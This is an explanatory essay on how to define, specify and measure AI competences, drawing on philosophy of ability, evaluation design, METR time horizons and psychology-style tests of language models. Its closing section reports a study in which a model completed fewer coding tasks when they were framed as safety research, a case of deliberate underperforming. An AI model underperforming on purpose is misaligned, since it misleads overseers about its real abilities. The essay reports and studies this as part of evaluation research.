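# What It Means for an AI System to Have a Competence, and How Competences Break Down into Parts

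## What it means to say that an AI system can do something

To say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has a competence is to claim that it has a standing capacity to complete a certain set of tasks. Companies make such claims when they sell a model as able to write software, and regulators assess them when they ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon. "Capability" and "ability" usually mean the same thing as "competence". Philosophers and linguists debated what it means to be able to do something long before language models existed, and several of their distinctions also apply to machines.

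The makers of a hypothetical program claim that it can translate spoken French into spoken English in real time. Their evidence is a recording in which the program interprets one speaker for a minute without a mistake. The recording proves that the program did so once. The claim also covers voices the program has never processed and sentences nobody has yet spoken, and it implies that the faultless minute was not luck.

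Checking the claim requires making it specific. The *task set* is the range of inputs and situations over which someone claims the competence, together with what counts as success on each. For the invented interpreter, a single task might be a twenty-second stretch of a radio interview, and the set might include all such stretches by adult speakers of standard French but exclude songs and noisy cafés. The *success condition* is the test that an output must pass for one task to count as completed. Perhaps the English must keep the meaning and start within three seconds of the French. *Performance* is what the system does on a particular occasion. It can be worse than the competence, as when a bad connection cuts out half a sentence, or better, as when the program guesses a mumbled name and happens to be right. A test score summarises performances, so it can understate or overstate competence.

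If one success isn't enough to show that a model can do a task, we need to decide what success rate would be enough. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning in language models, defines capability by P(q), the probability that a model solves task q within a fixed budget of computation. It sets two thresholds, a vanishingly small ε and a higher δ, which is above 0 and at most 1. If P(q) is below ε, the task is out of the model's reach. If P(q) is at least δ, the model has the capability, which the paper contrasts with a lucky guess. Between the thresholds, the model succeeds on some tries and fails on others. With δ at 0.9, the invented interpreter might have the capability to translate a newsreader (97 good translations in 100 tries), fall between the thresholds on a fast talker from Marseille (40 in 100) and never succeed with a speaker of Breton.

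The right value of δ depends on how the system will be used, so no experiment can find it. For example, 0.8 may be enough for a tourist, but a court should require more. The definition also applies to one task at a time, so a claim about a whole task set requires deciding how much of the set must meet the threshold.

### A disposition to succeed

The invented interpreter keeps its competence when nobody is speaking to it. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition. A disposition concerns what a thing would do under certain conditions, and a thing can have one even if those conditions never occur. Vetter's *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of a vase that stays fragile while it is in bubble wrap.

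Many dispositions are not abilities, such as Vetter's examples of the disposition to get angry when provoked and the disposition to let implicit bias sway one's judgement. One proposal for distinguishing abilities is that they are dispositions to do what one intends. It descends from the "conditional analysis", on which a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. A second proposal, which Vetter draws from the epistemologists Ernest Sosa and John Greco, is that abilities are dispositions to succeed in what one does. Vetter rejects both as complete definitions. The case against the first is that a cyclist who skids on a wet road makes a series of skilled corrections with no time to intend any of them. This is useful for thinking about machines because it shows that an ability can be exercised without intention. The second proposal requires only a standard of success, which a set of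 tasks supplies. Even if it fails as a definition of human ability, it describes well enough what people claim when they say that software can do something.

Some philosophers would object to calling what a program can do an "ability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word for powers that relate an agent to an action. Under that definition, a person's power to speak French is an ability but their power to understand it is not, since understanding a sentence is not typically an action. A program that is not an agent would have no abilities at all. The definition suits a theory of human action, but a buyer of the hypothetical interpreter needs a word that covers understanding as well as speaking, and the answer to the buyer's question doesn't depend on whether the program is an agent.

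Competences come in degrees. Vetter observes that we call one glass "more fragile" than another, but one person "*better* able" to play the piano than another, which grades the quality of the playing. Competences can also be graded by reliability and by the range of tasks they cover. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives each AI system a number on each of eight dimensions of capability, rather than a verdict of "can" or "cannot". Each number has a standard deviation, which expresses how unsure the researchers are about it. A system can have a definite level of skill even when the available data give only a rough estimate of it.

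### General and specific ability

A trained tennis player on a train, with no racquet, can serve in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the ability the player keeps on the train *general*, and the ability the player has only on court with a racquet and a ball *specific*. The invented interpreter always has the general ability to interpret French, but it has the specific ability to interpret this speaker now only if the microphone works and the program is running.

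The philosopher Simon Kittle calls a general ability "global" if its owner can exercise it across a wide range of conditions and "local" if the range is narrow. An interpreter that works only in a silent studio has a local ability, which it keeps even on days when no studio is free. Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on a thing's internal make-up, from wide ones, which also depend on its surroundings. This distinction is unusually clear in software. Two identical copies of the invented interpreter have the same narrow abilities, but if one of them can consult an online dictionary of medical terms, it may be able to interpret a surgeon when the other cannot.

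Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific abilities are more basic. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity to exercise it. John Maier has suggested the reverse, that to have a general ability is to have the specific ability under a certain range of circumstances. Maier's view is closer to a tester's position, because a tester only observes a system handling particular inputs under particular conditions and has to infer general abilities from those cases.

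### How a language model works

A disposition needs an explanation. Philosophers use the term "functional analysis" for explaining a capacity as the organised exercise of simpler ones. Applying this method to current AI requires a little knowledge of how the systems work.

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; in models that handle speech, a token can stand for a fraction of a second of sound. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, components called *attention heads* move information from one position in the text to another. For example, the numbers for the French word "avocat", which means either "lawyer" or "avocado", can come to reflect the word "tribunal" a few places earlier. Other components then rework the numbers at each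 position separately. These intermediate numbers are the model's *internal activations*. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

The model's *parameters* are numbers that determine what each component does to the numbers that reach it. A large model has billions of parameters, and *training* sets their values. A training algorithm runs the model on a very large amount of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further training then favours outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. When somebody uses the finished model, the parameters usually stay fixed and only the activations change, depending on the *prompt*. The prompt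 is the text or sound given to the model, and it may contain instructions and worked examples as well as the material to be translated.

### Learning, inclination and knowledge

The distinction between training and use matters because people often confuse being able to do a task with being able to learn it. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people call a child intelligent because of how well the child learns, but an expert intelligent because of what the expert can already do. One word covers both abilities because they are so closely linked in people. Even so, an expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Drexler argues that separating learning from doing is standard practice in AI, since each released version of a system can be a fixed piece of software. Systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a reward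 signal shapes behaviour, use their skills afterwards without receiving any reward. AI developers can also pass on a learned skill by copying a file, rather than by teaching it as people do.

The invented interpreter on sale today cannot interpret Occitan, even if its makers could add the language with a week of further training. As Drexler adds, the ability to learn is a capability in its own right. It has its own tasks, such as using a hundred hours of recordings in a new language to produce a system that interprets it. Language models blur the line between having a competence and being able to learn it, because they can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt and apply it at once, with no change to their parameters. If a user pastes in a glossary of sailing terms and the translations improve, the improved competence belongs to the model together with the glossary, and an honest claim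 about it mentions both.

Competence also differs from inclination. A general-purpose chatbot may translate French very well and yet answer a French question in French, because nobody asked for a translation. A developer may have trained a model to refuse certain requests that it could carry out. A system may also tend to do something it does badly. The invented interpreter, for example, might produce confident-sounding English whenever it picks up Breton and get nearly all of it wrong. What a system does by default is therefore a poor guide to what it can do, and knowing what it can do is not enough to predict how it will behave.

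In linguistics, "competence" has a narrower sense, which the study of AI has partly inherited. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of language in concrete situations. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so Chomsky studied an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is never hindered by distraction or a short memory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky* compares this method to Galileo's, because the early physicists found laws of motion by setting aside friction and air resistance.

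"The clerk who the judge who the minister appointed dismissed has appealed" follows one of Chomsky's patterns and obeys the rules of English. It means that the minister appointed the judge, the judge dismissed the clerk, and the clerk has appealed. Most listeners get lost in it, but Chomsky attributed the difficulty to limits on memory, and so to performance. In his view, the listener's competence still covers the sentence. By contrast, if the invented interpreter's task set includes French sentences built like this one and the program regularly loses track of the judge halfway through, then it lacks part of the competence its makers claimed, however much French grammar its parameters encode.

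Chomsky also denied that knowing a language is a disposition to behave in certain ways. His argument, which Tsohatzidis (2020) reconstructs and attacks in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, concerns a hypothetical English speaker whose brain injury spares the language centres but blocks any use of them, even in thought. The speaker later recovers without relearning anything. Chomsky held that before recovering, the speaker knew English but had no ability to use it, so the knowledge and the ability must be different things. The philosopher Anthony Kenny replied that the speaker had kept the ability and lost only the capacity to exercise it. Chomsky objected that Kenny had invented this sense of "ability" to rescue the theory that knowing a language is an ability. Tsohatzidis sides with Kenny. Footballers and conductors cannot exercise their skills while asleep, but nobody thinks they lose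 those skills when they fall asleep and regain them without practice when they wake.

The point about sleep seems right, and it applies equally to an interpreter that is switched off. But it doesn't settle whether the rules of grammar are present in the speaker's mind and help to produce the speech, which was Chomsky's main concern. Tsohatzidis notes that neural networks can follow a pattern that rules describe without consulting any stored rules. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a person or a machine is using such rules. Linguists have since replaced the pair of terms with "I-language", the system inside a speaker's head, and "E-language", language outside it, though the old labels are still widely used, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

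Engineers use "capability" in different senses. Karlapalem (2023), in *A Case for Competent AI Systems*, uses it for what a system is expected to deliver and "competency" for what the system does successfully, giving the example of a motel guest who could ordinarily avoid obstacles but one night walked into a closed glass door. A specification sheet for the invented interpreter could list "French to English, live" as a capability in Karlapalem's sense before the program had translated a single sentence correctly. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) uses "capability" for a fine-grained requirement on a model's behaviour. Its researchers trained 100 versions of one language model to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones and scored each version on eight such requirements. The scores helped predict how accurate a version would be on unfamiliar kinds of review, although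 for some requirements, versions that scored higher were less accurate on those reviews.

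## Stating the tasks, the standard of success and the system

The makers of the invented interpreter say that it "translates spoken French into spoken English in real time". This claim is too loose to be proved wrong. If the program mangles a phone call, the makers can blame the line. If it falls ten seconds behind a speaker, they can say that ten seconds is close enough to real time for most conversations. To make a claim that could turn out false, they must state before the test which inputs the program will face, what counts as success on each, how often it must succeed, under what conditions, and which system is being tested.

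Suppose they commit to testing the interpreter on 200 two-minute excerpts of spoken French. It succeeds on an excerpt if its English never runs more than three seconds behind and bilingual raters agree that the English preserves the meaning. It must succeed on at least 90% of the excerpts. Twenty-one failures would now refute the claim, although generalizing from the result to French outside the 200 excerpts requires statistical inference.

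### Queries and success conditions

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin use the term *operationalisation construct* for a set of inputs, called *queries*, together with a success condition for each one. Each query is a situation that gives the system a chance to show the competence. For adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is that the output equals 57.

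One competence can have several constructs. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who can supposedly tell Ming vases from forgeries. An examiner could ask him to judge vases one at a time or to list the features that reveal a forgery, and he might do well at one task and badly at the other. A test of the interpreter could have raters compare the English with the French, or have English speakers listen to the translation alone and answer questions about what the French speaker said. Raters might fail a clumsy translation that still lets every listener answer correctly.

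The same query can be turned into different inputs. If the query is the pair 23 and 34, the input to a language model can be "What is 23 + 34?" or the same question preceded by five worked examples. Harding and Sharadin treat the rule that turns queries into inputs as a background condition, because changing the rule can change the output. In the interpreter's case, the query is a stretch of speech, and the input may be a clean studio recording or audio from a phone on a restaurant table.

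The makers also have to say where the excerpts come from. If all 200 came from the evening news, the claim would cover only the interpreting of newsreaders. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a 27-question form for people who publish tests of AI systems, which includes the source of the inputs. Recordings of real use, for example, are realistic but raise privacy problems and may be unrepresentative. The form also covers the type of input and output, such as text, sound or video. This matters because an interpreter that receives typed transcripts of the French can do well without being able to recognise any spoken words.

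The length of an excerpt affects how demanding the test is. Two minutes of speech contain roughly 20 sentences. If one bad sentence spoils an excerpt, a program that gets each sentence right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will get through a whole excerpt with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. To reach the 90% target, it has to be right on about 99.5% of sentences. Short excerpts can also hide a fault. A program that needs 1.02 seconds to process each second of speech falls 2.4 seconds behind over two minutes, which may be acceptable, but 72 seconds behind over an hour-long lecture.

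The invented makers also have to define "preserves the meaning", including whether the English fails if it drops an "I think" or turns a formal "vous" into "you guys". They might rule that an excerpt fails if the English omits, adds or reverses anything a listener would act on, and have a third rater settle disagreements between two. Bordes and colleagues note that expert judges carry authority but are slow and expensive, and that a test needs several of them per item. Automatic scoring against a reference translation is cheap and repeatable, but it's only useful if the score tracks what people care about. A program that counts shared words could mark down "the lawyer refused" because the reference has "counsel declined", and barely penalize a missing "not". The three-second limit is easier to check, once the makers choose among several ways to measure the delay.

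### Whether the test fits the competence

A precise test can still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists call the match between a test and what it is supposed to measure *construct validity*, and Harding and Sharadin apply the psychologists' criteria for it to AI. A construct has *face validity* if it seems a sensible match for the competence. It has *convergent validity* if other constructs for the same competence give the same results, as when two interpreters rank in the same order by the raters' scores and by the listeners' questions. It has *divergent validity* if it stays distinct from tests of other competences. For example, if every program with a pleasant English voice scored well, the raters would probably be judging the voice.

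Harding and Sharadin think AI researchers discuss *ecological validity* too little. A test is ecologically valid if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose the 200 excerpts come from radio interviews, where people speak one at a time, close to a good microphone. A broadcaster could rely on the result, but a hospital could not, because its patients mumble, alarms go off and a misheard drug name can kill somebody. The proportions of each kind of input should match too. If six in ten of the hospital's conversations are admission interviews, about six in ten of its test excerpts should be admission interviews.

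A *benchmark* is a fixed set of queries with a rule for turning the results into a score. It lets different laboratories run the same test, but a fixed test can't fit every use. Harding and Sharadin argue that every benchmark has an "operationalisation gap", a difference between what it measures and the competence that matters in use. They conclude that a benchmark can test a competence but can't define it. Some competences, such as writing beautiful poetry, may never have a good benchmark because nobody can fix the success condition in advance.

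### How the rate of success shapes the claim

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, expresses competence as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its *time horizon*, the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. To find it, researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then have a model attempt the tasks and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives a predicted chance of success for every task length. One way to write such a curve is

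p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours. It may finish in twenty minutes, or fail in five.

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it fails about half of its attempts, and a stricter standard can shorten the horizon drastically. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model it had measured, had a horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success but only 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.53, and if the same curve holds that far, the horizon at 90% is about 14 minutes. It would then be fair to say that the model can do fourteen-hour tasks by a 50% standard, or fourteen-minute tasks by a 90% standard.

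The invented interpreter's makers could use the same tactic. If it makes errors at a constant rate and gets through two minutes without one 90% of the time, then it gets through about four minutes 80% of the time and about thirteen minutes half the time. Its makers could truthfully advertise a thirteen-minute horizon, but about half of the thirteen-minute speeches it interpreted would contain a mistake.

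A horizon also depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Its estimates for the same models shifted, and METR (2026) attributed most of the shift to the new tasks and to random noise between runs.

The success condition also limits which tasks can be included. A computer can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether a research idea is any good. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that models' abilities at work relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon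 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff had models design new evaluations, none of which the staff found useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on checkable tasks therefore can't support a claim about research work in general, much of which is deciding what is worth doing.

Naam (2026), a technology writer, estimated the gap between benchmarks and use in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by comparing horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with horizons derived from work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a separate index of scores. But one would expect a large gap if company work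 is messier than benchmark tasks, and a buyer should want to know which kind of task a horizon describes.

### What an average hides

An accurate success rate over a whole task set can still mislead someone who wants help with one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's own coding agents, which are models that carry out long tasks step by step using software tools, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human intervention. For particular kinds of work, OpenAI estimated 79% success for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These two rates aren't components of the 46%. They cover August 1 to October 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which doesn't describe them as limited to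 tasks of two to four hours. But they do show how widely success can vary between kinds of work.

An average success rate can also change while the system stays the same. The 46% was up from 23% in March, and OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. For example, an agent that does only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and succeeds on 79% of the former and 25% of the latter, would have an overall rate of 36% if monitoring made up a fifth of its tasks and 52% if it made up half. Its overall rate would rise by 16 points without the agent getting better at either kind of task. OpenAI's agents probably did get better between March and October, but the doubling alone doesn't prove it, because the mix of tasks may also have changed.

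Researchers at Google DeepMind use the word "jagged" for systems that match experts on hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, argue that developers should measure this unevenness and report it as a profile. People are uneven too, but in familiar ways. A person who can interpret a lecture on tax law can nearly always interpret an order for coffee, so an employer needn't check the simpler task, whereas someone does have to check it for a model.

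Suppose that 160 of the invented interpreter's 200 excerpts come from studio programmes and 40 from callers to a phone-in. If the program succeeds on 158 of the studio excerpts and 22 of the calls, its total is 180, exactly the promised 90%, but it fails on nearly half of the calls. The makers can rule out such a result by promising a minimum, say 80%, for each kind of speech as well as a total. This program would not meet the stricter claim, which would matter to a helpline considering buying it.

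### What bears the competence

The claim must also specify which system it is about. "The interpreter" could mean the bare model, which takes a list of tokens and outputs a score for each possible next token. It could mean the model with its *scaffold*, the software around it that cuts the sound into pieces, picks tokens from the scores, looks up names in a glossary and plays the English aloud. It could mean the product running on particular machines. It could also include people, such as a speaker who has learned to pause after every sentence so the program can catch up.

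These systems differ in what they can do. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that took agents between four and eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In those cases, an agent and a person completed the task together. The later figure of 46% counts only tasks that agents finished by themselves, so it concerns a different system. Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish a model's ability to do something from a user's ability to do it with the model, and evidence for the second isn't automatically evidence for the first.

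Harding and Sharadin adopt a narrow convention on which a language model is its architecture and parameters, or in other words the mathematical function these compute. They treat the software that splits text into tokens, the procedure that picks a token, the prompts and the tools as background conditions. They defend this convention by pointing to how engineers work. Researchers have raised a model's score on abstract puzzles by changing only how the software splits the text, and it seems natural to describe that as getting more out of the same model.

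They also admit that the choice is largely a matter of convention, and they offer a rule for making it, which they call the "fixed point" perspective. It makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffold as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations, and as a background condition if testers vary it. If the invented makers test their program sometimes with a glossary and sometimes without, the glossary is a condition. If every test uses the same software to detect where sentences end, that software is part of the system being tested. A scaffold that chains many calls to a model in complex ways may amount to a new model.

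The rule is useful in practice because it stops people from crediting a bare model with results that it achieved only with help. But it also makes the boundary between system and conditions depend on how people run their tests. If one laboratory tries the interpreter with different sentence-detecting software, that software changes from part of the model into a condition, even though the product has not changed.

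Distinguishing the model from its surroundings matters most when the surroundings prevent a competence from showing in the system's output. Harding and Sharadin consider a content filter that catches every harmful output before a user sees it. The model and filter together can't produce such output, but the model alone still can. The filter *masks* the model's ability, as bubble wrap masks the fragility of a vase. Testing the whole system can therefore show what customers can get from the product, but not what a thief could do with a copy of the parameters, which depends on the model.

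### Competence as a property of agents in contexts

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, which is close to what this report means by competence. They argue that this disposition always belongs to a system made up of the agent and parts of its context, such as tools, surroundings and other agents, and never to the agent alone.

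The argument starts with a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. Connected, these are disposed to light any bulb screwed into the socket. No single part or pair of parts has that disposition, so it belongs to all three together. To apply this reasoning to harder cases, Barack and Jaegle borrow the idea of a *fink*, something that stops a disposition from showing just when its trigger arrives. A device that short-circuits a wire whenever someone connects a battery is a fink. They argue that nothing can be its own fink. If a system's own make-up prevents the response, the system never had the disposition. So if a proposed system would fail to respond when triggered, either it lacks the disposition or somebody has drawn its boundary in the wrong place.

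They then adapt a story by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about a man with Alzheimer's disease. He is in Manhattan without any aids and eventually reaches a museum, because the street grid limits how lost he can get. A second man with the disease carries a notebook of directions and gets there much faster. A third has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. The men differ in what surrounds them, and Barack and Jaegle conclude that the ability to navigate belongs to the man together with his notebook or street grid.

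Barack and Jaegle raise the obvious objection themselves and call it "profound". A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. Similarly, the notebook might be something the navigator needs rather than part of the system that navigates. They answer with a *specificity condition*, under which a part of the context belongs to the system if it is in the smallest system that can do the task and isn't also present across other types of task. Oxygen isn't part of the system, because the man needs it to play tennis and do sums as well as to navigate. The notebook of directions is, because it helps only with navigation. They expect the condition to settle the central cases but leave some troublesome ones.

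Another worry is that if every change of context made a new system, nobody could test the same one twice. A man in Manhattan in the morning, for example, is in a different context from the same man in the evening. Barack and Jaegle reply with a comparison to the line y = mx + b. Changing the slope m or the intercept b, which are the line's parameters, gives a different line, while changing x only moves along the same line. In the same way, they say, some features of a context can vary without making a new system and others can't, but they don't specify which.

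The argument shows that performance depends on context, but it is less successful in showing that an agent alone has no competence. The tennis player on the train needs a racquet to serve, but still has something that the other passengers lack, and coaches and employers need a word for it. Harding and Sharadin's model behind a filter is a similar case. The choice between the two views often makes no practical difference to someone writing a specification. The notebook is part of the system on one view and a condition on the other, but either claim can be tested as long as the writer lists the notebook.

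### "Real time" as a test case

The words "in real time" cause difficulty for both views because they are about speed. Two copies of the invented interpreter with identical parameters could produce the same English, word for word, at different speeds. On the makers' servers, the English runs 1.8 seconds behind the French, while on a five-year-old phone with no connection, it runs seven seconds behind.

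Harding and Sharadin adopt the convention that a model is a function, which pairs each input with an output and has no speed. The function is the same whether a machine takes a millisecond or a month to compute the output. They deliberately leave out hardware because, they say, people rarely make claims about what a model can do on particular chips. This is reasonable for most tasks. Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke (2022) observe in *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems* that every computational task requires a physical one, but that what matters is the information that comes out. But in live interpreting, the time the physical process takes also matters.

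Harding and Sharadin allow for claims about a model on particular hardware. One way to make such a claim is to treat the chip as a background condition. Saying that the model can interpret in real time would then mean that it reliably does so under some conditions, including some choice of chip. A model that needs a minute per sentence today would gain the competence as soon as somebody built a fast enough chip, with no change to the model. That might be useful to an engineer planning next year's product, but not to a customer standing in a railway station with the old phone. The fixed-point rule does better, since it makes the servers part of the system if every test uses them. However, they stop counting as part of the system as soon as one tester tries a laptop.

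Barack and Jaegle seem to be in a stronger position because their view lets hardware into the system from the start, but under their specificity condition, whether the hardware belongs depends on how it is described. The interpreter needs a chip for everything it does, including tasks with no deadline, such as translating a recorded lecture overnight. By that reasoning the chip, like oxygen, stays outside the system, and what remains can't interpret anything in real time. But if the part is described as "a chip fast enough to keep up with speech", it belongs to the system, because only live interpreting needs one. The condition gives no guidance on which description to use.

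Neither rule can replace a decision by the people who make the claim. The makers in the invented example should name the model version, the scaffold, the servers and the connection quality, and hold them fixed during the test. The speakers and topics should vary from excerpt to excerpt. A seven-second delay on a disconnected phone would then not count against the makers. A mountain guide who wants to use the program out of signal range needs a separate claim about the phone, and on these numbers that claim would be false.

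## Inferring competence from test results

Testers can't observe a competence directly, so they infer it from performances, and the inference can go wrong, for example when the test is faulty. In the invented test of the interpreter, the program succeeded on 158 of 160 studio excerpts but on only 22 of 40 calls to a phone-in, which suggests that it can't interpret people on the telephone. Suppose the testers then discover that their own playback software had been speeding up the calls, and once they fix this, the program succeeds on 35 of the 40. Then it could interpret telephone speech all along.

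Chomsky separated competence from performance to explain why people stumble over sentences of a language they know. Psychologists turned the distinction into a method for testing infants and animals. Before concluding that a creature lacks an ability, they look for obstacles that could have hidden it, remove them and test again.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that AI researchers should adopt a method psychologists use with babies, which is to test for a competence with tasks that don't require unrelated abilities. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but the cause may be poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore had babies watch puppet shows, which requires no hand control. The babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface,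 as if the floating object surprised them.

Removing an obstacle can also provide evidence that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract needed to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

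Most of Firestone's examples of machines come from image recognition. Researchers can make a program call a cat a dog by altering the photograph too slightly for people to notice. This mistake doesn't prove that the program sees nothing the way people do, because the program receives exact pixel values, while a person receives only what the screen and the eye preserve. Researchers gave several programs a simulated retina and searched for alterations that would still fool them. The alterations that worked added visible dog-like features to the cat, and people shown the pictures for a moment called them dogs too.

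Testers can also put people under a machine's constraints. One program, which had to choose from a fixed list of labels, labelled a meaningless pattern of bars a "crossword puzzle". No person would do that unprompted, but when Zhou and Firestone gave people such patterns with a short list of labels, people chose the program's label more often than chance would predict.

In other cases, a fair test requires different materials for people and programs. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small crop of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply below a critical size. The accuracy of image-recognition programs declined gradually on the same crops, which some researchers took as a deep difference between programs and people. But those crops came from experiments on people. When other researchers selected crops using the programs' responses, the programs' accuracy dropped just as sharply.

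Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. People and networks had the same two labels to choose from, and the researchers ruled out sharpness of vision as an explanation. Firestone concludes that these networks actually lacked the competence. This conclusion applies to the kinds of network in that 2018 experiment, not to every later system that handles images.

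### What holds a language model back

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, extend the argument to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. They think researchers watch for models that succeed without competence but rarely consider that a competent model might fail.

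A test may require a skill unrelated to the competence it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, a tester can ask it which of two sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and tell it to reply with 1 or 2. The tester can also skip the question and check which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Hu and Frank compared the two methods and found that comparing probabilities often gave better results. A model can be sensitive to grammar without being able to answer questions about it.

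Extra demands distort a comparison when only one side faces them. In one experiment, people outperformed language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

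A model may also fail a test because it gets too little computation. A language model that must answer immediately has only one pass through its layers, and theoretical work shows that one pass isn't enough for many problems with sequential steps. If the model writes out intermediate steps, it can build on them. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing without writing anything. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who made lamps from glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

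Finally, one process inside a model can interfere with another. Researchers trained networks on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The networks first memorised answers and then developed a general method. They still did badly on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the method. This is a clear case of competence without performance, but these networks did only arithmetic, and researchers could identify the general method. In a large language model, interference is much harder to tell apart from a missing competence.

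Whether a limit is an extra obstacle or part of the task depends on which competence is claimed. If the invented interpreter produces excellent English whenever it has ten seconds to work, it is competent to translate, even if it fails under a shorter limit. But the three-second limit is part of live interpreting, so a program that always needs ten seconds lacks the competence its makers claimed.

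### Competence in a model's probabilities

A *base model* is a language model that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. It only continues text, so when asked for a one-word answer to a question, it may write three more questions. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that a base model that cannot answer in the required format may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to possible continuations. Their example is the false-belief test, which psychologists use to study whether children understand that other people can be wrong.

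In one version of the test, Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study while he isn't looking. The tester gives the model this story followed by "Ed thinks the keys are in the" and compares the probabilities of the two places. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the score

log₂( p(start) / p(end) )

where "start" is the place where the object was and "end" is where it is now. A positive score is correct if Ed didn't see the move. The model never has to produce an answer in any format.

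*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compared probabilities in this way for 17 models on 192 versions of such stories. One of the models was the largest base model in the OLMo 2 family, whose developers publish their training data, so the researchers could check that the stories weren't in it. When Ed had not seen the move, this model favoured the correct place in 98% of the stories that ended "Ed thinks the keys are in the" and 83% of those that ended "Ed goes to get the keys from the". People get about 83% of false-belief questions right. A test that required a neatly formatted reply could have missed this ability.

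The probabilities also revealed a weakness in the half of the stories where Ed watches the move and so has a true belief. On these, the same model favoured the correct place in 75% of the "goes to get" versions but only 35% of the "thinks" versions. English speakers often use "thinks" when they consider a belief mistaken, and Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models have learned this association, which would help the model when Ed is wrong but mislead it when he is right. The base model was therefore more competent than its written replies might suggest, but less competent than its 98% implies. This fits the earlier research that *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reviews, which found that models were commonly sensitive to what characters believe, but less so than people, and that small changes to the stories disrupted their answers.

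### Able but disinclined

A system may also score below its ability because of what it tends to do. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported testing its GPT-6 Astra model on matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as research on making models more capable. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated what the model could do.

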